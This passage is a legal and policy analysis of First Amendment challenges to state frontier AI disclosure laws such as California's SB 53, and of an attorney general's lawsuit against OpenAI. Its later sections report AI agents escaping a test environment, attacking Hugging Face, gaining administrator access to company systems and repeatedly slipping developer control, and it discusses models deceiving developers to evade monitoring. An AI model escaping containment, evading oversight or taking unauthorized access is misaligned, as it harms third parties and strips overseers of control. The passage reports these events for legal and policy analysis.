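Meta then turned to the US Supreme Court, telling Justice Elena Kagan that the rules had forced it, Google and others to ban political ads in Washington, according to MediaPost's *Meta To SCOTUS* (2026). Law360's *Meta Wins Stay Of Wash. Ad Case Amid High Court Cert. Bid* reports that in October a state judge paused an order requiring Meta's "full compliance" while the company seeks review. An appeals court official had also put the order on hold in 2022. More than six years after suing, the state has won at every level but still cannot use the order to make Meta disclose the missing information.

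Meta's *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2026), filed on November 13, asks whether a state may impose disclosure duties that make it "financially irrational" for platforms to carry political speech. It also argues that the Washington decision conflicts with the one about Maryland.

### Why Maryland lost

Maryland passed its law after Russian operatives used social media to interfere in the 2016 election. It covered websites that sold political ads and had at least 100,000 monthly US visitors. Within 48 hours of a sale, a site had to post who had bought the ad, who controlled the buyer and how much the ad cost. The site also had to keep records of the ad's audience and number of views for state election officials to inspect. The attorney general could ask a court to order the removal of an ad that broke the rules, and defying that order was a crime.

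The law took effect in July 2018. In August, publishers including *The Washington Post* and *The Baltimore Sun* asked a federal court to block it. The trial judge applied strict scrutiny and granted a preliminary injunction that protected only the publishers.

In the Fourth Circuit's *The Washington Post v. McManus* (2019), Judge J. Harvie Wilkinson upheld the injunction for a unanimous panel. He found that the law failed even exacting scrutiny, so he did not decide whether strict scrutiny applied. He agreed that platforms will drop political ads that bring extra costs and legal risks, an argument Washington's judges later rejected. Google had already dropped them in Maryland. Newspapers also had an objection of their own, because the law dictated what they had to publish.

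Maryland's evidence was poor. The state itself said that Russian operatives had mainly used unpaid posts, which the law did not cover. Most of their paid ads were about divisive subjects such as race and guns and did not mention a candidate or ballot question, so the law did not cover those either. The state could not identify any foreign political ad that had run on a news site.

| | Maryland | Washington |
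|---|---|---|
| Who sued | Newspaper publishers | The state |
| Court | Federal | State |
| When | About a month after the law took effect | After an earlier judgment against Meta and new complaints |
| Information the public could get | Buyer and price | Buyer, price, audience and number of views |
| Who had to identify an ad as political | The buyer | The platform |
| State's main purpose | Deterring foreign interference | Informing voters |
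| Facts on record | No foreign ads found on news sites | Admitted violations and an estimate of the cost of complying |
| Result | Law blocked for the publishers | Law upheld and penalty affirmed |

Maryland's law demanded less than Washington's in some ways. It let platforms rely on the buyer to say that an ad was political, while Washington's required Meta to work that out for itself. The content of the laws therefore does not explain why Maryland lost and Washington won.

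The courts reached different results partly because the challengers were different. Wilkinson limited his ruling to the newspapers and declined to discuss social media, and Whitener distinguished it on that basis. Meta overstates the conflict when it tells the Supreme Court that Washington's justices expressly disagreed with Wilkinson. But Gordon McCloud correctly pointed out that Wilkinson's reasoning about platforms' incentives did not depend on their being newspapers, so the two courts do disagree, even if their decisions are compatible.

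Timing also helped Washington. Maryland had to defend its law with predictions, while Washington had two years to gather evidence, and by then Meta had admitted that it broke the law and that it was able to comply. But even if Maryland had waited, its law would still have served its chosen purpose badly, because it did not match Russia's methods.

### What would carry over to a frontier AI case

California, New York or Illinois could also sue in its own courts, and *Younger* abstention would help keep the case there. Washington is in the Ninth Circuit, but its state judges did not have to follow that court's ruling in favor of X.

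A record of repeated violations would also help. Whitener described Meta as "a willful repeat offender with vast resources", and that history made its complaints about burden less convincing. An attorney general could build a similar record by settling a first case for a small sum and suing only if the developer broke the law again. The frontier laws penalize only large developers, which would also struggle to argue that they could not afford to write a safety framework. However, developers with that much money can keep appealing for years.

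The legal test, exacting scrutiny, is much less likely to carry over. It developed mainly from cases about elections and political groups. In a 2021 case about charities' donors, several Supreme Court justices wrote that it applies to compelled disclosure "[r]egardless of the type of association", and a state could try to extend that reasoning to AI. But a safety framework does not reveal anyone's associations, and California lost the 2021 case. Mungia's approach would suit the frontier laws better, but only three justices adopted it, and he was considering records of past sales, not assessments of future dangers.

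*McManus* would be of limited help to a developer, because Wilkinson's main concern was that platforms would stop carrying other people's political speech, and a duty to publish a safety framework does not create that risk. A developer would do better to cite his rejection of Maryland's claim that it could act before foreign ads appeared on news sites. He wrote that states may not "broadly conjure hypotheticals in support of expressive burdens". A state defending a law about catastrophes that have not yet happened would need to answer that point, for example with test results showing what current models can do.

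Washington's law and California's SB 53 differ most in their penalties. Washington could fine Meta for each of hundreds of ads, while an AI developer publishes only a few safety documents a year. At SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation, California would have to prove 25 violations to match the fine against Meta. Washington had spent $3.5 million on the case by 2022, more than three maximum fines under SB 53. Its law also let the state recover three times that spending from Meta.

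Ferguson's willingness to sue is therefore weaker evidence of what California would do than it first appears. With the invented numbers used earlier for an ordinary case, a $24.66 million penalty would lower the break-even chance that the law survives from 71 percent to about 40 percent.

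## SB 53 and the RAISE Act, duty by duty

A developer challenging SB 53 would attack particular duties, some of which are much more vulnerable than others. The ban on lying about safety does not compel anyone to speak. The duty to summarize assessments of catastrophic risk resembles the climate risk reporting requirement that the Ninth Circuit blocked in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*.

The table ranks the duties in California's SB 53 from least to most exposed to a First Amendment challenge. The statutory text comes from AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. The decided cases all concern other laws, so the ranking relies on comparing those laws with SB 53.

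| Duty | Who gets the information | Closest decided case | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not making false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Nobody | *Chiles v. Salazar*, on fraud | Low |
| Protecting whistleblowers | Employees, who get a notice of their rights | *CompassCare v. Hochul* | Low |
| Publishing basic facts about each new model | The public | *Stolfi*, on drug prices | Low |
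| Following the safety framework | Nobody | *Volokh v. James* | Fairly low |
| Reporting serious incidents | The state, in confidence | *Sanchez*, on a company's own emissions | Moderate |
| Publishing a safety framework | The public | *X Corp. v. Bonta* | Moderate |
| Summarizing risk assessments of internal use | The state, in confidence | *NetChoice v. Bonta*, on risks to children | High |
| Summarizing risk assessments of each new model | The public | *Sanchez*, on climate risk reports | High |

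### Lies, whistleblowers and basic facts

Under SB 53, what a frontier developer tells people about catastrophic risk, or about how it manages that risk, must not be "materially false or misleading". A large developer also may not mislead people about whether it follows its framework. Neither rule applies to a statement that was made in good faith and was reasonable at the time.

A developer can obey the ban on false statements about catastrophic risk by saying nothing, so it would have to argue that the law restricts speech rather than compelling it. The ban also applies outside advertising. An executive who tells a podcast host that AI-made plagues are science fiction is arguably making a statement about catastrophic risk. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) that the First Amendment protects some lies, including the lie about military medals in that case.

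California would answer that the good-faith exception protects honest opinions and that states have long punished companies for deceiving the public. In *Illinois ex rel. Madigan v. Telemarketing Associates* (2003), the Supreme Court unanimously let Illinois's attorney general sue fundraisers for misleading donors about how much of their money would reach charity. Under *Madigan*, a state can punish fundraisers for lying about that figure, even though *Riley* bars it from making them announce the figure to donors.

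The whistleblower rules mostly regulate how a developer treats its staff. A developer may not punish safety employees for reporting a serious danger or a violation of the law, or make them sign contracts that forbid such reports. It must also notify them of their rights, which is compelled speech, but the Second Circuit applied *Zauderer* to a similar notice in *CompassCare*. These rules matter little to the attorney general's calculation, because employees can sue themselves and the $1 million penalty does not cover this part of SB 53.

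The duty to publish basic facts about each new model is also easy to defend. Every frontier developer must publish the model's release date, supported languages and output types, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Customers need this information to choose a model, and facts such as which languages it supports are not seriously disputed. A court would probably not find the duty burdensome, because a developer can include the facts in the system card, a technical document that many companies already publish with a model.

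### Reporting incidents to the state

A frontier developer must report any "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services. Three of the four kinds of incident involve actual harm, such as a loss of control over a model that kills or injures someone. The fourth involves a model that uses deception to get around its developer's monitoring. This deception counts only if it occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

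A developer would cite *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), which held that a report to the government is compelled speech even if it stays confidential. It could add that the fourth kind of incident requires a judgment about future danger.

The state would reply that most of these reports only recount what happened inside the company, like the emissions figures in *Sanchez*. In *Riley*, the Supreme Court suggested that North Carolina could publish the financial forms it made fundraisers file, so making a company file facts with an agency seems less objectionable than making it announce them to an audience. The reporting requirements might even survive strict scrutiny, since often only the developer knows about an incident early enough for the state to respond.

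Lawmakers also made the duty easier to defend before passing the bill. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) notes that amendments limited some kinds of incident to those that actually cause harm.

### Publishing a safety framework

A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes how it "approaches" ten subjects. These include how it decides whether a model is dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside testers, and how it protects unreleased models from theft.

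California would first cite the court's statement in *X Corp. v. Bonta* that a platform's existing policies may be commercial speech. The legislature found that the major developers had already adopted frameworks voluntarily, so their duty is largely to publish what they have. According to the committee's analysis, the bill also "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures", so a developer can decide what to promise.

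The developer would answer that SB 53 requires more than publication. Under AB 587, a social media company without a policy on hate speech could report that it had none, and the Ninth Circuit still blocked the requirement. SB 53 makes a large AI developer without a framework write one, which strengthens the objection in *Volokh* to building a policy around the state's definition.

California's best reply is that a state can require a dangerous business to have a safety plan, as federal rules already do for many chemical plants. Once the plan exists, publishing it tells people a fact about the company. On this view, requiring a framework is an ordinary safety rule, and only the duty to publish it needs a First Amendment defense.

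The rules on updates are also open to challenge, though less obviously. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version within 30 days, along with a "justification". In *X Corp.*, Judge Smith treated a company's reasons for its policies differently from the policies themselves, and the Eleventh Circuit blocked Florida's demand for a "thorough rationale" each time a platform removed a post. A developer changes its framework far less often than YouTube removes comments, so its argument that the requirement is burdensome would be weak. But it could still object to the state making it defend its decisions in public.

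### Following the framework

The duty to follow the framework mostly regulates conduct. If a developer has promised to keep an unreleased model on isolated computers and then connects those computers to the internet, California can punish the developer for connecting them.

The developer could argue that it made the promise only because the state required one. It could also repeat Judge Jacobs's objection in *Volokh* to letting an attorney general police a company's own policy. Some safeguards limit what a chatbot will say, and a developer might cite *Moody* to argue that those limits are its editorial choices.

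The developer chooses the safeguards in its framework. Akerman makes a similar point about Illinois's law, contrasting it with Colorado's SB 24-205 because Illinois does not tell developers what their models should say or do. The more practical problem is that a company worried about penalties can write a framework so vague that it is almost impossible to violate.

### Summarizing risk assessments

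When a large developer releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, how much outside evaluators were involved, and any other steps it took under its framework.

This is the duty most like the climate risk reports. The court in *Sanchez* objected to making companies predict an uncertain future. A developer would argue that the chance of its model helping to kill 50 people is at least as hard to predict as the cost of a carbon tax. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to require disclosure of "facts rather than judgments", and they consider a law harder to defend when it requires interpretive assessments, such as whether training data is biased.

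SB 53 requires developers to summarize the assessments they carried out under their own frameworks. California could defend this duty by distinguishing test results from predictions. If a model answers 120 of 200 questions about handling viruses as well as an expert would, that score is a fact about the product, whereas the claim that the model is unlikely to cause mass death is a prediction. A summary of completed tests looks more like an emissions figure than an opinion on climate strategy.

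"Results" probably include the conclusion as well as the score. The framework must also explain how the developer decides whether a model's capabilities "could pose a catastrophic risk", so the developer cannot easily report only the scores. California's courts could read the duty more narrowly, as New York's highest court did with the hateful conduct law, and accept a report that gives only the tests and their scores. This is another reason for the state to prefer its own courts.

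The committee's analysis of SB 53 would help both sides in a dispute over evidence. It describes a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which students used chatbots to identify four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour. The exercise would help the state answer the complaint in *The Washington Post v. McManus* that hypothetical dangers cannot justify burdens on speech, though the state would also want more recent tests. But the analysis also acknowledges "considerable disagreement among experts" about the risk from rogue or deceptive AI. A developer could cite that passage with the Ninth Circuit's glyphosate ruling, in which an unresolved scientific dispute was enough to defeat a required warning.

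A large developer must also send the Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models, such as using an unreleased model to write its software or run its experiments. Lawmakers originally wanted the public to see these assessments but later made them confidential.

Confidentiality weakens the argument that the internal-use summaries are commercial speech, because customers never see them. But Smith's criticism in *NetChoice*, that secret reports do less to inform the public, is weaker when the purpose is to warn the government. California could also argue that it has no good alternative, because it can't test a model that exists only inside a company the way it can test a public chatbot. The internal-use summaries are therefore more likely than the public ones to face strict scrutiny, but the state may have a better chance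 of justifying them under that standard.

### Does "catastrophic risk" impose the state's view?

The duties to publish a framework and summarize risk assessments both depend on a term that the state defined. Sokhansanj and Arnold warn legislators not to make businesses "adopt the government's framing of contested issues", and a developer would argue that SB 53 does that. A company that thinks a model escaping human control is fantasy must still publish a plan for managing the risk, which suggests to readers that the danger is real.

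The state would naturally reply that the company can write that it considers the risk negligible. California made a similar argument in the climate case, without success. According to Mondaq's *What's Next for SB 253 and SB 261*, the state's lawyer told the Ninth Circuit that a company could report that climate change posed no material risk to its business, and that a company could disclose supply problems caused by the war in Ukraine without commenting on the war.

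California would do better to argue that its definition does not take a political side. AB 587 used terms such as "hate speech" and "extremism", which people apply differently depending on their politics. SB 53's definition uses deaths, injuries and dollars, so applying it does not require deciding whether an outcome such as a billion dollars of damage is bad. Developers also set their own thresholds for when a model becomes dangerous. The definition excludes risks from information that is already public in much the same form, so developers do not have to judge whether the contents of chemistry textbooks are too dangerous to repeat.

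That seems a good answer to the objection about framing, since a state can hardly regulate a hazard without naming it. A law requiring labels on light bulbs that contain mercury has to mention mercury. But the definition does not settle how likely a catastrophe is, and a developer could still call that question controversial.

### Are safety disclosures close enough to a sale?

Some of the disclosures are much more closely tied to a sale than others. The basic facts about a model resemble a product label. A risk summary also concerns a particular product, although a customer who wants help writing emails may not care whether the model could assist a bioterrorist. A bank giving a model access to its computers has a stronger reason to ask whether the model might launch a cyberattack. The framework describes the company's practices as a whole, and the internal-use summaries can concern models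 that nobody outside the company can buy.

Sokhansanj and Arnold advise states to connect disclosures to a product and explain how the disclosures help users evaluate it. SB 53's findings do this only weakly, so California's lawyers would have to show how customers use frameworks and risk summaries. Evidence that hospitals or banks read them before signing contracts would help.

California could also argue that safety disclosures matter to investors, since a catastrophe could bankrupt a developer. In *Sanchez*, the court treated emissions figures as commercial partly because they "bear on capital transactions" (quoted by WilmerHale). But that argument did not save SB 261, even though the law was entirely about financial risk. The argument would therefore help California more with incident reports and test results than with forecasts.

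Akerman compares Illinois's law to federal securities laws, which make companies disclose information and leave the public to judge it. The comparison explains the purpose of the frontier laws well, but it does not settle whether the disclosures are commercial speech, because a safety framework is not tied to a particular sale the way a prospectus is tied to a sale of shares.

If the disclosures are commercial speech, California can assert a strong interest under Central Hudson. Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports that the state defended AB 2013 by citing an important interest in transparency. For SB 53, it could cite preventing mass death. It would still need evidence that publication makes such an event less likely, such as cases in which outside researchers found errors in published assessments and developers then corrected them.

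### Where New York and Illinois differ

New York's framework duty is slightly more demanding than California's. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires a large developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" the same ten subjects, while SB 53 requires it to describe only how it "approaches" them. The extra detail could make frameworks more useful, which would help New York under Central Hudson. But it also gives a developer more to challenge. The text does not define "in detail", so a developer could argue that it cannot tell how much detail will satisfy the attorney general.

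The RAISE Act also lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services write rules, including "additional reporting or publication requirements". A challenge to those rules would probably be premature until the office writes them. The Ninth Circuit held the same about age checks in the SB 976 case. But if the office adopts a long list of specific questions, the law will start to resemble AB 587.

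New York and Illinois, unlike California, bar a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state until it files a statement about its owners, offices and contacts. These facts are routine, but a developer could argue that the rule is a prior restraint, a requirement to get the government's permission before speaking. It would have to persuade a court that releasing a model is speech. The argument would also be stronger if officials could refuse a complete statement, but neither law expressly gives them that power.

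Illinois's yearly audit raises a different problem because it may require a developer to publish someone else's criticism of its work. The auditor must describe any material failures to comply, recommend improvements and assess the company's internal controls, and the developer must then publish a redacted copy of the report. Sokhansanj and Arnold suspect that this kind of disclosure makes judges wary.

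The state would answer that it does not write the criticism. The developer hires the auditor, the auditor reports mostly on what the developer has done, and the developer can publish a reply. Public companies already publish their auditors' reports on their accounts.

The audit could also help Illinois avoid a fight over a subpoena like the one in *First Choice*, though audit reports will not start until 2028. Developers will send the redacted audit report and reports of serious incidents directly to the attorney general. In California, incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, and in New York the new office need only consider passing them to the attorney general.

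Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws a de facto national standard. As a result, one state's loss in court could matter less. A developer that defeated SB 53's framework duty in 2027 would still have to publish a very similar document under the RAISE Act unless it also won in New York, so it might gain little from suing California alone.

### What would remain if one duty fell

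All three laws contain a severability clause. SB 53's clause protects the law's remaining provisions and remaining applications, so a ruling that a duty is invalid for one developer need not end it for others. New York's clause protects the rest of the law but does not mention applications. Illinois's clause refers to the state's general rule on severability.

In California, a severability clause does not settle whether the rest of a law survives when part of it is struck down, as in the dispute over the children's code. Judges ask whether they can remove the invalid words cleanly, whether the rest of the law works without them, and what legislators would have wanted.

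A court could easily remove the risk summaries, because they have their own numbered paragraph and every other duty works without them. It could also strike out the "justification" for changes to a framework without affecting much else.

Removing the framework duty would do more damage. A single sentence requires a large developer to write, implement, comply with and publish the framework. A court could delete the words about publication and leave developers to follow a private plan, but under *NetChoice* even writing a document for the state can be compelled speech. If a court struck down the whole duty, the rule about complying with a framework would apply at most to frameworks that developers had adopted voluntarily. The risk summaries would have a similar problem because they describe assessments made under the framework.

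California could lose the framework requirement, the best-known part of SB 53, and still have a usable law. Incident reports, whistleblower protections and the general ban on lying about catastrophic risk would probably survive. They do not depend on the framework, and the legislature praised incident reporting and whistleblower protections separately in its findings.

### Two possible first cases

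California is choosing between two hypothetical developers, Alder and Birch. Alder releases a model and publishes basic facts about it but leaves out the summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments. Birch promises in its framework that outside biologists will test every new model before release. It skips the test to beat a rival to market, then publishes a report claiming it followed its framework.

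| | Alder's missing summary | Birch's broken promise |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged violation | Failing to publish a required document | Failing to follow its framework, and lying about it |
| Main evidence | Alder's own website | Internal records, or a whistleblower |
| Best First Amendment defense | The state is compelling a prediction | The state compelled the promise |
| Closest precedent | *Sanchez*, for Alder | *Madigan*, for California |
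| What a constitutional loss could cost | The duty to publish risk summaries, with a precedent against similar duties elsewhere | Probably less, if the court rules only on false statements |

California could easily prove its case against Alder because the summary is plainly missing, but the case would be hard to defend on appeal. The parties would argue almost entirely about whether the state can require the summary. Every large developer owes the same kind of summary, so *Moody* would do little to protect California from a ruling that blocked the duty for all of them. Alder could also publish a summary the day after the state sued, which would not erase the violation but would make the company look cooperative.

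Birch would probably argue that its promise does not count because SB 53 forced it to make one. That argument could put the whole framework duty at issue. California could reduce this risk by relying mainly on Birch's false claim of compliance, since a state can punish lies in a filing it requires, such as a tax return. If Birch misunderstood what counted as an outside test, the good-faith exception might defeat the false-statement claim, but it would not excuse the failure to follow the framework.

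The harder task would be proving what happened inside the company. California might need a subpoena, unless an employee came forward.

The invented numbers from the earlier example show how these differences could affect the decision to sue. Assume California has a 50 percent chance of successfully defending the risk-summary duty and is certain to prove that Alder broke it. A win is worth $10 million as a precedent plus a $1 million fine, a constitutional loss costs $20 million, and litigation costs $2 million. The expected value of suing Alder is then −$6.5 million. If severability protected the rest of SB 53 and reduced the cost of a constitutional loss to $12 million, the expected value would rise to −$2.5 million, and the break-even chance that the duty survives would fall from 71 to 61 percent.

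The assumptions for Birch are an 85 percent chance that the law survives and a 70 percent chance of proving the violation. A constitutional loss costs $10 million, and the investigation raises the cost of litigation to $3 million. If the state fails to prove the facts, the case creates no precedent against the law. If a win is worth the same $11 million, suing Birch is worth about $2.5 million, and it stays worthwhile if the chance of proving the violation is above 38 percent.

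A cautious attorney general would therefore sue Birch and not Alder, even though Alder has told the public less. If every state did the same, developers would learn that making specific promises is riskier than leaving out documents. They could protect themselves by promising less and omitting the risk summaries, and the public would get less of the information the laws were supposed to provide.

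## What California's attorney general has done since SB 53 took effect

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety promises, publicly accused OpenAI of violating SB 53, which was then in its second month. The group alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that the company's own safety framework required. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their frameworks, so the allegation gave Attorney General Rob Bonta a possible first case.

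OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity risk as "high", a first for the company. The Midas Project read the framework as requiring models with that rating to have protections against misbehavior by the model itself, such as deceiving its developer. OpenAI told *Fortune* that it was confident it had complied with SB 53. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the extra protections were required only for a model that could also work on its own for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do. Bonta's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation.

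No separate case over the model has become public. The allegation resembled the one against Birch, the hypothetical developer that broke a promise in its framework, but it was harder to prove. The state would have had to establish what OpenAI's document meant before a court considered any constitutional question. If the judge had accepted OpenAI's reading, the case would have ended, and other developers would have learned that vague wording is a good defense. Fear of a First Amendment fight could also have deterred Bonta, but the dispute over the wording is enough to explain why no case has become public.

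### From new staff to a subpoena

*California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* (Cease, Weaver et al., 2025) reported in November 2025 that Bonta was already planning to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" to help enforce California's recent AI laws. His office has since created an AI oversight unit. These steps are some evidence that he intends to use the new laws, though the staff can also work on cases under older ones.

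An incident in July 2026 led to a lawsuit. According to the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, hundreds of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from an OpenAI test environment. The agents, which ran on experimental models, attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source AI models, for about two and a half days. OpenAI has said it found out only when Hugging Face told it days later.

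In August, Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, opened an investigation into OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. His office's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) mentions a letter in which a coalition of states demanded that OpenAI stop the tests until it could show it could run them responsibly.

Bonta's investigation of OpenAI was public by early September. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarizes a Politico article, lists the laws he said he was watching: consumer protection, antitrust, data security, privacy and civil rights. The list does not include SB 53. The summary also says that Bonta cleared OpenAI's corporate restructuring in 2025 in return for a binding agreement that included security commitments. If OpenAI broke that agreement,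 he might be able to enforce it without relying on any disclosure law.

At the end of September, Bonta told a business conference that AI companies were "a top priority for our office" (Cheng, *Rob Bonta*, 2026). At about the same time, he served OpenAI with a subpoena (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

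*First Choice*, the April ruling about a subpoena to a pregnancy center, had made it somewhat easier to challenge such a demand in federal court. The complaint alleges that OpenAI resisted less openly, by handing over public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications with outsiders, and by refusing to give details of every incident it knew about.

### What the lawsuit alleges

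Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, in the state's Superior Court in San Francisco. The complaint makes two main accusations.

The state's first allegation is that OpenAI endangered the public. It alleges that OpenAI adds safeguards to the models it releases but deliberately omits or removes them while training and testing new ones, and that it tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with exploitable flaws. OpenAI has told Bonta's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The agents' targets included a foreign government's databases of health information and OpenAI's own internal systems, where agents gained administrator access.

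The second accusation is that OpenAI misled customers and the public when it assured them that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies".

Bonta wrote in a newsletter that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags" (quoted in The News International, *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major lab has identified (Barmann, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*, 2026). He also said the company had cooperated with Bonta's office and would continue to.

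### The caption does not settle whether SB 53 is in the case

The caption at the top of the complaint cites two older laws, the Unfair Competition Law (UCL) and section 3494 of the Civil Code, which lets public officials act against a public nuisance. A reader could easily conclude from the caption that Bonta left SB 53 out.

That conclusion would be premature because the UCL's ban on unlawful business practices lets a plaintiff borrow a violation of almost any other statute and treat it as unfair competition. The borrowed statute usually appears in the causes of action, deep in a complaint, so a UCL suit can depend on a law that its caption doesn't mention. Neither the first eight paragraphs of this complaint nor Barmann's account of the suit cites SB 53, but a claim that borrows it could appear later in the complaint.

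If the state did borrow SB 53 in a UCL claim, OpenAI could argue that the borrowed duty violates the First Amendment, and a court that agreed would create a precedent against that duty. The state's other UCL theories would survive such a ruling. This would be a cautious way to test the statute, much like Florida's suit against Snap, which paired a contested new law with an older one.

Either way, Bonta did not build the case mainly around SB 53, and that choice needs an explanation.

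### Why the Unfair Competition Law is attractive

The ban on fraudulent practices in California's Unfair Competition Law covers statements that are likely to deceive the public. The attorney general does not have to prove that anyone believed them or lost money. The ban does not require companies to publish anything, and misleading commercial speech has no First Amendment protection under *Central Hudson*, so a state that proves deception avoids the dispute over compelled speech.

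OpenAI could still argue that its assurances were not commercial speech. Nike made a similar argument in *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), after an activist sued it under the UCL and California's false advertising law over its public statements about working conditions in suppliers' factories. Nike said it was taking part in a debate about globalization. The California Supreme Court ruled against it 4–3, because Nike was making factual claims about its own operations to potential customers.

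OpenAI's statements about how it tests models look much like Nike's statements about factories. *Kasky* defines commercial speech more broadly than the Ninth Circuit did in X's case, and California trial judges must follow *Kasky*. The US Supreme Court agreed to review *Kasky* but dismissed the case in 2003 without deciding the question. OpenAI could ask the Court to take up the question again, so a UCL claim still carries some First Amendment risk.

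Losing a First Amendment dispute under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) would weaken the state's enforcement powers much less than losing one over SB 53. If a court held that a blog post about AI safety was a contribution to public debate, the UCL would still apply to false advertisements for cars and face cream. A ruling against SB 53's framework duty could leave the state with no such duty to enforce.

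Bonta's office had also planned to use the UCL on AI companies before SB 53 existed. In January 2025, it told developers in its *California AG’s Legal Advisory on the Application of Existing Laws to AI* that consumer protection, civil rights, competition and privacy laws already applied to them. MLex noted that some of the laws the office planned to use were decades old, and suggested that the UCL might be particularly applicable. A UCL suit in 2026 therefore continues an approach that the office cannot have adopted to protect SB 53.

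### Which law allows larger penalties?

The UCL's maximum civil penalty is $2,500 per violation, so California would need 400 violations to match a single maximum fine of $1 million under SB 53.

Those 400 violations may be easy to find, because judges have wide discretion over what counts as a violation. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a case about deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants, a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million. The trial judge had counted individual marketing materials among more than 200,000 violations of the UCL and the false advertising law, and imposed $1,250 for each violation.

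The method of counting could have an equally large effect on the case against OpenAI. The company admitted to more than 80 losses of control, which the table rounds to 80. The table's two figures for misleading statements are invented. The SB 53 column assumes, in the state's favor, that the law covers the conduct.

| What counts as a violation | Number | Maximum under the UCL | Maximum under SB 53 |
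|---|---|---|---|
| Each loss of control during testing | 80 | $200,000 | $80 million |
| Each misleading document OpenAI published | 10 (invented) | $25,000 | $10 million |
| Each time a Californian received a misleading statement | 100,000 (invented) | $250 million | Unclear, since the duty concerns making the statement |

California's Unfair Competition Law would bring larger penalties than SB 53 only if judges counted violations by the number of people who saw the company's statements. Judges could plausibly do that for a company with so many customers, but the state would need evidence of who saw the statements. If judges counted incidents or documents instead, SB 53 would bring larger penalties.

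Bonta may care less about money than about changing how OpenAI tests its models. SB 53's penalty clause lets him sue for fines but does not mention orders to stop a dangerous practice. Judges can issue such orders under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) or on the nuisance claim.

A public nuisance is a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right that the community shares, such as clean water or safe streets. The usual remedy is abatement, which requires the defendant to remove the hazard or pay for its removal. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court applied this theory to companies that had promoted lead paint for home use decades earlier. The companies eventually agreed to pay $305 million. Treating a software test as a nuisance is newer, and OpenAI will probably argue that it goes too far. But the claim is about what OpenAI did with its models, so it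 raises few questions about compelled speech.

### How well SB 53 fits the Hugging Face incident

*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the rogue AI hack did not reach SB 53's threshold for reporting serious incidents. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) cites Politico's conclusion that the hack fell outside the law's disclosure and enforcement rules.

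Most of SB 53's definitions of a reportable incident require actual harm, and nobody has reported that the attack hurt anyone. Agents that escape a test environment might partly meet the definition that covers deceptive models, but the state would have to prove both the deception and a greater risk of catastrophe.

By contrast, the incident was reportable under the European Union's AI Act, according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026), though Herbosch warns that future incidents might not be. The amendments that made SB 53's reporting duty easier to defend in court may also have kept it from covering this attack. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Pho that adopting a narrower law than his vetoed 2024 bill had been a mistake.

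In August, OpenAI asked lawmakers to close part of the gap by extending SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation and requiring developers to monitor those models for attempts to bypass a third party's security and reach confidential information. Constantin notes that OpenAI had once opposed the law and was the first major lab to call for changes to it. OpenAI could still argue later that SB 53 is unconstitutional, but its request would make doing so embarrassing.

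SB 53 could still apply despite the gap in the reporting rules. The complaint accuses OpenAI of ignoring its own policies and misleading the public about its safeguards. That conduct would come close to violating both the law's duty to follow a published framework and its ban on false statements about catastrophic risk. The framework must cover risks from the internal use of models, including the risk that a model will circumvent oversight.

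Bonta would still have had to show that SB 53 covered the facts. The policies that OpenAI allegedly ignored would have to be part of its published framework, which is unclear from the complaint's introduction. OpenAI's assurances would have to concern catastrophic risk. The attack on Hugging Face was a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, as SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk requires, but it did far too little damage to meet that definition. OpenAI could also argue that testing an experimental model is not "internal use". The UCL and nuisance claims avoid all these disputes.

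### Could Bonta have used both laws?

The UCL's larger remedies and familiar precedents explain why Bonta would use it, but not why he would leave out SB 53, if he did, because UCL penalties are normally added to any others.

The attorney general's office has combined general and specific laws before. When it sued the genetic testing company 23andMe over a data breach, it cited two privacy statutes along with the UCL, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Sues 23andMe Over 2023 Breach of Millions’ DNA Data*. That makes a complete omission of SB 53 somewhat more significant. But those privacy statutes plainly covered a company that had failed to protect customers' genetic data, while whether SB 53 applies to OpenAI's tests is open to dispute.

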